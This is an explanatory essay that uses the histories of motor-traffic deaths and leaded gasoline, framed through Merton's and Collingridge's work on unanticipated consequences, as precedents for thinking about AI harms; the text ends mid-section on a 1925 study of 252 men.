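# Unanticipated side effects of cars, the internet and social media as precedents for AI harms

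## What counts as an unanticipated side effect

Cars, the internet and social media all caused harms that nobody intended, and people debating how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often cite them as precedents. They usually argue that the makers of those technologies could not foresee the damage and that AI developers probably can't either. Some conclude from this that regulators should wait until the harms appear, since early rules would address the wrong problems, while others conclude that developers should slow down.

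*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar et al., 2024), whose nine authors include Jeff Dean of Google, draws three lessons from the spread of technologies such as broadband, mobile devices and social media. Deployment takes longer than technologists predict but has wider effects. Experts from other fields forecast no better than technologists. Negative side effects are often hard to predict until after wide deployment, "with social networking as the prime example". The paper allows that AI may be an exception to all three.

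How hard a side effect is to anticipate depends on who is trying. A harm might be impossible for any scientist of the day to foresee, obvious to a few academics whom nobody consulted, or obvious only to a company's own analysts. If nobody could have foreseen it, the sensible response is to watch closely after release, as Cuéllar and colleagues recommend. If the company's files already described the harm, more monitoring by the company would add little.

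### Merton's five sources of failed anticipation

An unanticipated consequence is an effect of a deliberate action that the people who took the action did not expect. "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, gives the standard account of why people fail to foresee such effects and names five sources of this failure. Merton was most interested in organisations, because they tend to write down their purposes, which lets a researcher compare those purposes with the results.

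1. Ignorance: the knowledge does not exist, or nobody can get it in time. A drug trial with 3,000 volunteers will very probably miss a reaction that strikes one patient in 100,000.
2. Error: people reason badly from what they do know, often by repeating a habit that worked before. In 1996 the internet provider AOL blocked obscene words by matching strings of letters, and residents of the English town of Scunthorpe found that they could not open accounts.
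3. The pull of immediate interest: someone wants the near result so much that later ones get no attention. A farmer irrigates for this year's harvest, and the water leaves salt in the soil that cuts yields years afterwards.
4. Basic values: a creed requires an act whatever follows from it. Merton borrowed his example from Max Weber. Ascetic Protestants worked hard and spent little out of duty, grew rich by doing so, and the riches wore the asceticism away.
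5. Predictions that change behaviour: Karl Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer, and the prediction helped to spur the labour movement that stopped it from coming true.

Ignorance is a good defence for failing to anticipate a side effect, but the pull of immediate interest is a poor one, because the information may have been available to anyone who looked. Andrews (2024) similarly argues in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that people sometimes treat a failure to anticipate harm as a moral lapse when it could equally be a matter of competence or incentives.

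The fifth source also distorts the historical record. When people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, the warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. Anyone who judges past pessimists by how many of their predictions came true will therefore undercount the useful warnings.

### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

Merton wrote "unanticipated" in 1936 but later used "unintended" as a synonym, and most social scientists now say "unintended consequences" for both, though the words mean different things. An effect is unintended if nobody was aiming at it and unanticipated if the people acting did not expect it. Every unanticipated effect is also unintended, since nobody can aim at a result they do not foresee, but people can expect effects they do not intend. Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller and advises the patient not to drive because the drug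 causes drowsiness, an effect the doctor fully expects but does not want.

When someone foresees a harm, weighs it and goes ahead, calling the result an "unintended consequence" tends to hide that decision. Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, made this complaint about the Vietnam War in 1972. In the popular account, successive American presidents had taken one small step after another into a quagmire that none of them foresaw. Ellsberg's research showed that military and civilian specialists had told them in detail where those steps led. The quagmire story suited the presidents because the public forgives leaders who didn't know the risks more readily than leaders who knowingly made a bad decision.

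An expected harm may still be justified. The principle of double effect, a test in moral philosophy that goes back to Thomas Aquinas, permits an act with a foreseen bad effect on four conditions: the act is acceptable in itself, the harm is not the aim, the harm is not the means to the aim, and there is a serious enough reason to accept the harm. Most consumer products easily meet the first three conditions, so the dispute is about whether the reason is serious enough and who got to decide. In the doctor's case, the patient who runs the risk also gets the pain relief and hears the warning. Many side effects of technology fall on people who get neither the benefit nor a warning.

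### Externalities

Economists call a cost like this an externality. It falls on people other than the buyer and seller, so the price doesn't include it. Suppose a workshop makes a chair for $70 and sells it for $85 to a buyer who would have paid up to $100. Each gains $15. But the varnish gives off fumes that cost the neighbours $40 per chair in medicine and lost work. A filter would stop the fumes and add $12 to the cost of making each chair.

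| Per chair | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | $100 | $100 |
| Cost to the workshop | $70 | $82 |
| Cost to the neighbours | $40 | $0 |
| Net result for everyone | –$10 | +$18 |

Without the filter, the chair leaves the whole group $10 worse off, but the sale still goes through because neither the buyer nor the workshop pays for the $40 of harm from the fumes. The workshop also has no reason to buy the filter, which would cut its profit from $15 to $3. If a tax or a court made the workshop pay for the fumes, a chair made without the filter would cost it $110, more than the buyer would pay, so the workshop would have good reason to buy the filter.

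The workshop faces the same incentives whether or not it knows about the fumes. But ignorance prevents the remedy, because nobody can set a $40 charge until someone has measured the illness and traced it to the varnish.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes a usual pattern in which the benefits of an innovation are expected, concrete and immediate and go to particular people, while the harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse, delayed and collective. As a result, people find out that a technology benefits them well before others find out that it harms them.

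Harm to the buyer is different because an honest label might prevent it. A customer who knew that the chair would collapse could avoid a bad deal, but the label would not protect the neighbours.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher at the University of Aston, turned the problem of timing into a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, lays out the reasoning. To avoid a harm, people must know that the technology has or will have the harmful effect, and they must be able to change the technology so as to avoid it. Early in a technology's life they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". Croy puts this in the form of an argument:

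- People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they unfold.
- Early prediction fails because it is unreliable.
- Reaction fails because the technology has become rigid.
- Therefore the attempt at control fails either way.

The rigidity comes from what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing many others. His example was the car. He held that in 1908 people could easily have altered its design and use but could not have anticipated air pollution or lead in gasoline, and that by the time of his book they knew about these harms but could no longer easily change the car. His claim about what people in the early twentieth century could foresee can be checked against records from the period.

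Collingridge made his claim more strongly in some passages than in others. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes a blunt version, in which social consequences "cannot be predicted early in the life of the technology". Elsewhere he wrote only that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible", which is much easier to defend.

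Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless, and much of his work beyond the dilemma is advice. He argued that if early prediction is unreliable, people should prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. In practice that means keeping several technical options open, favouring many small units over a few huge ones, and avoiding large costs that nobody can recover. Genus and Stirling (2018) show in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work.

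Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and a developer can't decide how much to spend on it without some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out that kind of prediction. Someone in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have budgeted for smog monitors. Croy therefore treats prediction as a matter of degree. Nobody in 1990 could foresee everything that would follow from electric cars, but people could forecast a good deal more than anyone could about the car in 1908.

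There is reason to think he is right, at least about physical harms, because new machines often do damage through mechanisms that are already understood. If a machine burns fuel or leaves waste, chemists can predict many of the effects because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it, innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table". According to the article, most successes of environmental and safety regulation over the previous forty years involved risks of this kind. Regulators have had more trouble with risks that work through a newly identified mechanism, depend heavily on how people respond to the technology, or come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. On this account, the effects of exhaust fumes should have been easier to foresee than those of a news feed.

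The dilemma also treats ignorance as a stage that passes with time, but interested parties can prolong it. The same article describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can sustain. Political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic end of the range, and the fleet overfishes. The uncertainty is real, but the people who profit from the catch influence how officials resolve it. It is worth checking for similar influence when a company or a ministry later pleads that too little was known.

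Writers on AI still use the dilemma. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), a review essay on AI and international law, uses it to describe the choice governments face between regulating an emerging field too little, which exposes citizens to risk, and too much, which drives innovation elsewhere.

### Four degrees of foresight

"Nobody saw it coming" can describe at least four situations. In rising order of blame they are:

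1. Nobody could have known. The science or the instruments did not yet exist. What helps here is monitoring after release, along with designs that people can change cheaply.
2. The makers could have known but did not look. Existing methods would have revealed the harm, and nobody with access to the product used them. A duty to test addresses this.
3. Outsiders warned and were overruled. The knowledge existed, but the people who had it could not stop or alter the product. More research would have changed little, and the remedy has to give such warnings some force, for instance through a regulator with the power to act on them.
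4. The makers knew and did not say. Disclosure rules, protection for whistleblowers and legal liability are the usual answers.

Only the first is unanticipated in the full sense. The second results mostly from two of the causes Merton identified, error and immediate interest. In the third, somebody anticipated the harm, and the makers may or may not have believed them. The fourth is an expected harm of the kind Ellsberg described, presented to the public as a surprise.

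The second and third share a difficulty. Santa Clara University's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* observes that a system's designer is not usually the best judge of the good or harm it will do, yet is often the person everyone else has to ask.

Placing a real case on the scale takes some care because hindsight makes a correct warning look more convincing than it did at the time. Cuéllar and colleagues quote a National Academies report that says commentators of all kinds have "an almost unblemished record of incorrectly forecasting" the long-run effects of technology. When many people predict disasters, some will be right by luck. A warning is good evidence for the third degree only if it identified the mechanism, rested on evidence available at the time and reached someone who could act on it.

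Evidence for the fourth degree, by contrast, is in private files. Lawsuits and leaks reveal it, often decades later, so a case that looks like carelessness today may turn out to be concealment. A technology can also fall under different degrees for different harms, or move from one degree to another over time.

For that reason, the first question about any of these technologies is who knew what and when, with names and dates. The second is how much harm the technology caused beyond what would have happened anyway. The third is whether the harm fell on users who had some choice or on people in the same position as the workshop's neighbours. The last is what reduced the harm. A law, a lawsuit, a better design and a change in habits can all arrive in the same decade, and the wrong one sometimes gets the credit. The time between the first solid evidence of a harm and its decline also shows how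 difficult and slow it was to control.

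## Deaths in motor traffic

Deaths in car collisions were obvious in a way that the harm from leaded fuel and exhaust fumes was not. Collisions happened in front of witnesses and often made the newspaper. The historian Peter Norton, in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, quotes a 1913 ruling in which the New York Court of Appeals called it "common knowledge" that the size and weight of cars could make them "a most serious danger".

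The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) lists 36 deaths in the United States in 1900, 1,599 in 1910 and 12,155 in 1920. The toll reached 17,870 in 1923, though counts from those years are rough. Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007), an article on how Americans came to see the street as a place for cars, reports that about three in four of the dead in cities were pedestrians. People argued about whether drivers should slow down or pedestrians should get out of the road.

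### Slowing the car down

Britain restricted motor vehicles before the petrol car existed. The Locomotives Act of 1865, usually called the red flag law, limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. It required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people riding or driving horses.

When Parliament passed the law in 1865, it had heavy steam traction engines in mind, which broke up road surfaces and frightened horses. Karl Benz did not patent his petrol car until 1886. By then Parliament had dropped the national flag requirement, in 1878, although someone still had to walk 20 yards in front. An 1896 act freed vehicles under three tons from the walker and allowed them up to 14 miles per hour. People now usually cite the 1865 law as an absurdly strict rule that held back the British car industry. That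 criticism is fair for roughly the decade between Benz's patent and the 1896 act, when Parliament still applied a rule meant for traction engines to cars, but it is weaker for the original decision to pass the law.

American states also began with low limits. The median state limit in cities was 10 miles per hour in 1906, and by 1919 Indiana had raised its own only from 8 to 10. Police could hardly enforce such limits, so some residents asked for governors, devices that stop an engine from driving a car above a set speed. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs in the mid-1920s, 318 wanted their cities to require governors and 161 did not. The speeds they suggested averaged about 35 miles per hour.

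### The Cincinnati vote of 1923

Cincinnati, Ohio, held a vote on requiring speed governors in cars. In 1917 the city limited cars to 8 miles per hour in the business district and 15 in residential districts, and in exchange told pedestrians to keep to sidewalks and crosswalks. Motorists generally ignored the limits, according to Cincinnati Magazine. In June 1922 a committee led by a lawyer named Eli Frankenstein announced a petition for an ordinance requiring every car driven in the city to have a governor set to 25 miles per hour. About 42,000 people signed, more than a tenth of the population.

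Walter Pentlarge, president of a company that made barrel stoppers, gave all $1,392.66 raised in support of the ordinance. He had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. Opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including some large corporations. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council all opposed the ordinance. Supporters bought quarter-page advertisements telling readers "Your vote may mean your life", and opponents responded with full-page advertisements.

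Some of the opposing arguments were forecasts from people with a commercial interest. Realtors expected property values to plummet, and insurance executives expected rates to soar. Other arguments had more substance. Cars from outside the city would need governors too, so the ordinance might keep visitors away. Alfred Allen, a former congressman, predicted that the courts would find the ordinance unreasonable. And because a governor restrains only the engine, a driver could shift into neutral at the top of a hill and coast down as fast as the car would roll.

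On 6 November 1923 the voters rejected the ordinance by 92,427 to 14,012. Only 13 percent voted for it, and the yes votes came to a third of the number of signatures. Some signers may only have wanted the question on the ballot, and some may not have been able to vote, but the campaign seems likely to have changed many minds. But money alone is a poor explanation for a margin of more than six to one, because the device had an obvious flaw and both the doctors' and the workers' organisations opposed it.

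Cincinnati recorded 103 motor vehicle deaths that year, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934. On the scale of foresight, these deaths belong with the harms that people warned about and others overruled, although here voters overruled the warnings in a public ballot. The case also fits the Collingridge dilemma badly because, unlike Collingridge's examples of air pollution and lead, people knew about crashes early, and an imperfect but usable remedy existed. Yet only 15 years after Ford introduced the Model T, enough businesses and residents already depended on fast cars to defeat that remedy easily.

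### How pedestrians became jaywalkers

Car makers, dealers and motoring clubs, who together called themselves "motordom", had won the vote, but the petition alarmed them. Norton argues that they learned from Cincinnati, more than from any other experience, that they had to change what people thought streets were for.

Custom and law favored pedestrians. Most Americans thought that anyone could use any part of a street, that children could play in it, and that a motorist who drove faster than a horse was responsible for any harm that resulted. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule that required pedestrians to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A safety expert complained in 1923 that juries almost always gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with parasols.

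Ridicule discouraged jaywalking better than arrests did. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. Chauffeurs in Chicago were already using the idea in 1909 to answer complaints about "joy riding". The industry didn't invent the insult, and police and safety reformers used it too, but motoring groups did much to spread it through the safety weeks that cities held in the 1910s and 1920s. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock courtrooms on the street and lectured them in front of a crowd. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking. At a parade in New York, a clown played a jaywalker while a Model T repeatedly bumped him from behind.

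In 1924, after the Cincinnati vote, the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, set up an accident news service for newspapers. Reporters filled in the chamber's forms, and the chamber used them to assign blame and sent the resulting statistics back to the newspapers. George Graham, the manufacturer behind the plan, had announced before any forms came back that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents.

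By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, the magistrate of New York's traffic court, had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of accidents. He suspected "a smoke screen, to hide motordom's own shortcomings". Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 articles using the word in 1924, against 119 in all the years up to 1922. The timing supports Cobb's suspicion but does not prove it, because the safety weeks were then also popularising the word.

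Los Angeles turned the new attitude into rules that people obeyed. A traffic commission dominated by motoring interests hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student at Harvard, to draft a code, which took effect in January 1925. It confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks, made them obey signals and set fines for jaywalkers. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations explained the rules every night for a week. Police then blew whistles at offenders, most of whom returned sheepishly to the kerb as an amused crowd watched. The club also promoted a bond issue to build tunnels for children walking to school. Other cities copied the code, with help from motoring groups working through the US Department of Commerce, and by 1930 most people accepted that busy streets were for vehicles.

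Keeping people out of the path of cars probably saved some lives. Deaths per mile driven fell by more than a quarter between 1923 and 1929, although total deaths rose from 17,870 to 29,592 because people drove so much more. This approach also shifted the burden of avoiding a crash from the drivers who created the danger to the people exposed to it.

### From the driver to the car

For the next few decades, safety campaigns concentrated on careless drivers and pedestrians and on better roads. Injury researchers asked why one person survived a crash that killed another. Hugh DeHaven, an engineer who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War, published a study in 1942 of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the human body can withstand great force if the force is spread over enough distance and enough of the body.

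In a crash, the car hits something and stops, and then the occupants, who are still moving, hit the inside of the car. For a steady stop, the average deceleration is the square of the speed divided by twice the stopping distance. At 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, someone who stops within 5 centimetres against a hard dashboard decelerates at about 180 times the acceleration of gravity. If a belt and a crumpling front end stretch the stop to 60 centimetres, this falls to about 15 times. Crash researchers at Cornell University collected injury reports from the early 1950s and found that people thrown out of a car died much more often than those who stayed inside. Seat belts both lengthen the stop and help keep people in the car. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point belt that cars still use.

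Carmakers offered some of these features, usually as options, but no federal law required them in ordinary cars. In 1965 a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused the industry of putting style and cost ahead of designs that it knew could prevent injuries. Its first chapter attacked the rear suspension of the Chevrolet Corvair, made by General Motors. The company hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. The publicity greatly helped the case for regulation. Government tests published in 1972 found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars, but Nader's broader argument, that makers could prevent injuries through design even when drivers made mistakes, did not depend on the Corvair.

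Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act later in 1966. It let the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles and left manufacturers to certify that their own cars complied. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the early requirements, which included seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windshield that resists penetration, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Manufacturers also had to notify owners of safety defects and, from 1974, repair them for free. People now cite recalls and crash reporting as models for regulating AI.

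Installing seat belts in cars did not get people to wear them. Regulators required 1974 models to have an interlock that prevented the engine from starting until the front occupants had buckled up, but drivers hated it and Congress banned the requirement within about a year. In 1983, long after belts had become standard equipment, fewer than 15 percent of people wore them. Use passed 80 percent by 2007, after states began to fine people for not wearing belts, starting with New York in the mid-1980s.

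### How far the death rate fell

Because Americans drive far more than they did in 1923, safety researchers usually divide deaths by distance driven. In *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which now sets the vehicle standards, estimates that 36,640 people died in 2025 while vehicles covered 3,323.8 billion miles. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Rates for earlier years are calculated the same way.

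| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 85 | 21.02 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 737 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1983 | 42,589 | 1,653 | 2.58 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 |

If the 1923 death rate per mile had applied to the distance Americans drove in 2025, nearly 700,000 people would have died. The early figures are uncertain, and the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives a lower 1923 rate of 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles. Progress also looks greater per mile than per person, because each person now travels further. By the council's figures, deaths per 100,000 people peaked at 30.8 in 1937 and were 13.4 in 2023, a fall of 56 percent.

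Most of the fall in deaths per mile since 1923 came before the 1966 act, so it can't be credited to federal regulation. The rate dropped by an average of about 3.1 percent a year from 1923 to 1966, and by about 2.7 percent a year after that. But it rose by 12 percent between 1961 and 1966, then fell every year until 1976. Cars with the new features replaced old ones only gradually, so they can't explain much of the decline in the first years after the act. The sharpest drop came in 1974, when deaths fell by 16 percent and mileage by less than 3 percent. Fuel was short that year, and the government had imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour.

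*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a report published by NHTSA, estimates that vehicle safety features saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019. The estimate draws on studies of how well each feature worked in cars on the road. The report attributes 552,174 of the lives saved, or 64 percent, to federal standards, and the rest to features that manufacturers adopted voluntarily. NHTSA's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits all 860,000 to the standards. The report puts the cost of the features, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn, at a little over $1 trillion, against $3.7 trillion in avoided medical bills, lost work and other economic costs.

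One estimate for 2019 helps separate the effect of vehicle safety technology from that of other changes. That year, 36,355 people died on US roads, and the technology saved an estimated 40,099 others. Without it, the same driving would have led to about 2.3 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles instead of 1.1. The rate in 1966 was 5.5, so other changes had cut it by more than half, and safer vehicles cut the remainder by about half again. The other changes include better roads, better emergency care and less drunk driving, and nobody has divided the credit among them precisely.

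The safety gains credited to vehicles also depended on what people did. The estimated number of lives saved rose from 4,275 in 1983 to 30,457 in 2007, and Simons and colleagues attribute much of the increase to people wearing belts. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports an earlier NHTSA estimate that belts saved 329,715 lives from 1960 to 2012. That is 54 percent of the 613,501 lives that Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* gives as the total.

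### Whether safer cars encourage riskier driving

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the new safety standards had saved no lives on balance, because drivers have less reason to be careful when a crash is less likely to hurt them. Someone who would have slowed to 45 miles per hour on a wet road might keep going at 50 with a belt on. The higher speed cancels part of the belt's protection for the driver and puts cyclists, who have no belt, in more danger. Economists now call this response the Peltzman effect.

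Peltzman used data from the years before regulation to estimate how the death rate varied with factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers. He then predicted what the rate would have been without the standards and found that the actual figures up to 1972 were about the same. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Occupants did somewhat better, but more pedestrians and other people outside cars died. In a longer treatment, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman described the evidence more cautiously, as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

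Critics disputed both Peltzman's conclusion and his statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other studies in which seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. The *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction, a serious problem because his method relied on predicting what would have happened without the standards. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found that the safety laws had substantially reduced deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting behaviour.

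A simpler explanation is that the standards' effect might have been too small for Peltzman to detect. Simons and colleagues estimate that vehicle safety technology saved 2,225 lives in 1972, only 601 of them because of the federal standards. In the same year 55,600 people died in traffic. An effect of about 1 percent would be very hard to see in a national total that also moves with fuel prices, the economy and the weather. Peltzman may therefore have been right that the standards had barely changed the death rate by 1972, even if his explanation was wrong.

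State seat belt laws later allowed a better test, because they raised belt use at different times in different places. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use from every US jurisdiction and accounted for the possibility that belt use and danger affect each other, for example because people buckle up more on dangerous roads. If belts made drivers reckless, as Peltzman predicted, deaths among people outside cars should have risen as more drivers wore them. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this, and found that belts reduced total deaths. But the reduction was significantly smaller than NHTSA assumed, perhaps because the most careful drivers tend to buckle up first. Since belts account for so much of the federal lives-saved figures, those totals may well be too high.

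## Lead in gasoline

Lead poisoning from car exhaust builds up slowly and is much harder to notice than a crash. But a government chemist warned of it in October 1922, almost four months before leaded gasoline went on sale. American drivers could still buy the fuel in 1995.

### What the lead did

In a gasoline engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, a spark ignites it, and the hot gas pushes the piston back. The more tightly the piston squeezes the mixture, the more work the engine gets from each gallon. But under high pressure, some of the mixture can explode instead of burning smoothly. The driver hears a knock, and the engine overheats and loses power. In the early 1920s, knocking limited how efficient car engines could be.

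General Motors looked for an additive to stop engine knock. Charles Kettering, its head of research, described the search at a federal conference (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). Iodine worked at about 3 percent of the fuel, but nobody could supply enough of it. Tetraethyl lead, a liquid that dissolves in gasoline, worked at only 3 cubic centimetres per gallon, less than a tenth of 1 percent. At first it left deposits that fouled the spark plugs, so the researchers added a bromine compound that carried the lead out through the exhaust.

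A team led by Thomas Midgley had found the additive in December 1921. According to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a penny's worth treated a gallon, and Midgley calculated in March 1923 that it could bring in about $36 million a year. The public also stood to gain. Many experts feared that oil would soon run short, and Kettering thought engines designed for the new fuel could be at least 50 percent more efficient.

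### The warning of October 1922

On 11 October 1922, William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor on the staff of the Public Health Service, wrote to the assistant surgeon general, A. M. Stimson, warning that adding lead to gasoline posed "a serious menace to the public health". Early production of the additive had already caused several very serious cases of lead poisoning, and he thought it highly probable that lead dust would stay near the ground on busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) uses government archives to reconstruct what followed.

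Collingridge may have been right that nobody in 1908 could have anticipated this harm, since the additive did not yet exist. But by 1922, before it went on sale, Clark had identified the poison, its source and where people would breathe it.

Stimson wanted the service to run experiments. The head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year, and that "the trial of the material under ordinary conditions" (in effect, selling it) would show whether it harmed people. He suggested relying on data from industry.

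In December the surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, asked the chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that would make the additive, whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He still predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

University scientists also wrote to warn General Motors about tetraethyl lead. One of them, Charles Kraus, had worked on the compound for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". Despite the warnings, the makers had not studied the danger. The Public Health Service could investigate but had no legal power to stop the sale, which began on 1 February 1923.

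### Safety research that the seller controlled

In 1922 General Motors wrote to Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and authority on poison gases, to try to arrange a study. Henderson wanted more independence than the company offered, and the plan lapsed. He later said that other specialists had probably received similar letters and had also asked for freedom to report what they found.

The company turned to the US Bureau of Mines. General Motors paid, while the Bureau supplied the laboratory and the authority of the federal government. Rosner and Markowitz found that the terms tightened as the work went on:

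- In September 1923 the Bureau agreed to issue no press or progress reports during the study, but it remained fairly free to report its final conclusions.
- In June 1924 it agreed to submit manuscripts to the company "for comment and criticism".
- In August 1924 the new Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up to sell the additive, asked for "comment, criticism, and approval". The Bureau accepted.

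Bureau officials also avoided the word "lead" in their letters, since one of them thought it would prejudice readers if a letter leaked. Despite the ban on early publicity, a General Motors research director told the American Medical Association in July 1924 that the study would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

### The Bayway poisonings

Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey had a unit of 49 people who made tetraethyl lead. In the last week of October 1924, five of them died and 35 others fell severely ill. The concentrated liquid enters the body through the lungs and skin and damages the brain. Some of the men hallucinated or became violent, and hospital staff put several in straitjackets. Kovarik also gives a total of seven deaths at the plant.

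Workers were constantly exposed to lead because they had to open the reaction vessels between stages and press half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots. DuPont engineers had visited in September and found the precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential company history. New Jersey's labour commissioner said nobody had told him of any danger. The makers therefore knew of the risk to workers and did not disclose it, but they had not investigated the risk to the public.

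A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Midgley blamed workers for ignoring instructions and washed his hands in the additive at a press conference to show that brief contact was safe. About a year earlier, he had taken a long break in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. Reporters and labour activists soon uncovered more deaths at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the fuel.

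The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings and called the danger of lead building up in streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the Bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let lead dust collect. The *American Journal of Public Health* then carried an unsigned editorial that reported "complete safety" for the public. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, had written it.

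### The conference of 20 May 1925

Cumming invited the companies and their critics to Washington. Ethyl had suspended sales by then. Cumming began by telling them that no federal law gave his service authority over the product. Henderson pointed out that the government would have had full authority if gasoline were a food.

Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, argued that the public health experts had an easier job than the companies because they had only one question to answer, while the companies also had to consider the nation's fuel supply. He called the result of years of research an "apparent gift of God", a few drops of liquid that might let each gallon go 50 percent further. He did not think the companies could give it up over animal deaths in some experiments. He said they should be guided by "not fears but facts" and stop only if harm was proven.

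Some evidence supported him. Thousands of filling stations had sold the fuel for up to 27 months with no confirmed poisoning of a customer. City inspectors in Cincinnati had interviewed filling station workers and found no cases. A Navy officer had flown for ten hours with leaded exhaust blowing in his face and felt fine afterwards. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, saw nothing in city statistics to justify a ban.

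Henderson answered that one should expect this of a slow poison that few doctors could recognise. Ordinary physicians in the hat-making town of Danbury, Connecticut, had failed to diagnose mercury poisoning in men whose hands shook too much to lift a glass of water.

Robert Kehoe, a physiologist who worked for the companies, put leaded gasoline on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated. When he measured the lead in their bodies, the two groups had almost the same amount, because dust from old cans of the additive, stored in the same room, had contaminated all of them. Kehoe concluded only that the experiment had failed, but Henderson thought it showed how readily lead would spread from wherever people used it.

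Hamilton objected mainly to the scale of the exposure. Employers might make a single plant safer, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" She knew of no lead industry that had become entirely safe even under medical supervision. She asked the chemists to find a substitute, as British chemists had done in 1917 after a solvent used on warplanes killed 12 workers.

In a speech on 21 April 1925, Henderson correctly predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens" (Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). In a private letter, he argued that nobody should introduce such a substance for general use "until it is proved harmless".

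Howard and Henderson disagreed about the burden of proof. Howard's rule works fairly well when a danger appears quickly, because people can withdraw the product after the first few injuries. When a poison accumulates for years, most of the harm is done before anyone can prove it. Henderson's rule also has a problem, since nobody can prove that anything is completely harmless. But the companies sold the fuel without even a modest independent study, although Henderson had offered them one.

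The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of experts to report by January. It also asked that public money pay for the investigation and that a second public conference hear the results. Some delegates wanted the resolution to demand that sales stop until then. Howard objected "most strenuously", and the final version only praised Ethyl's decision to suspend sales temporarily.

### The study of 252 men

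The committee took seven months. Public Health Service doctors examined 252 men, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati, in five groups:

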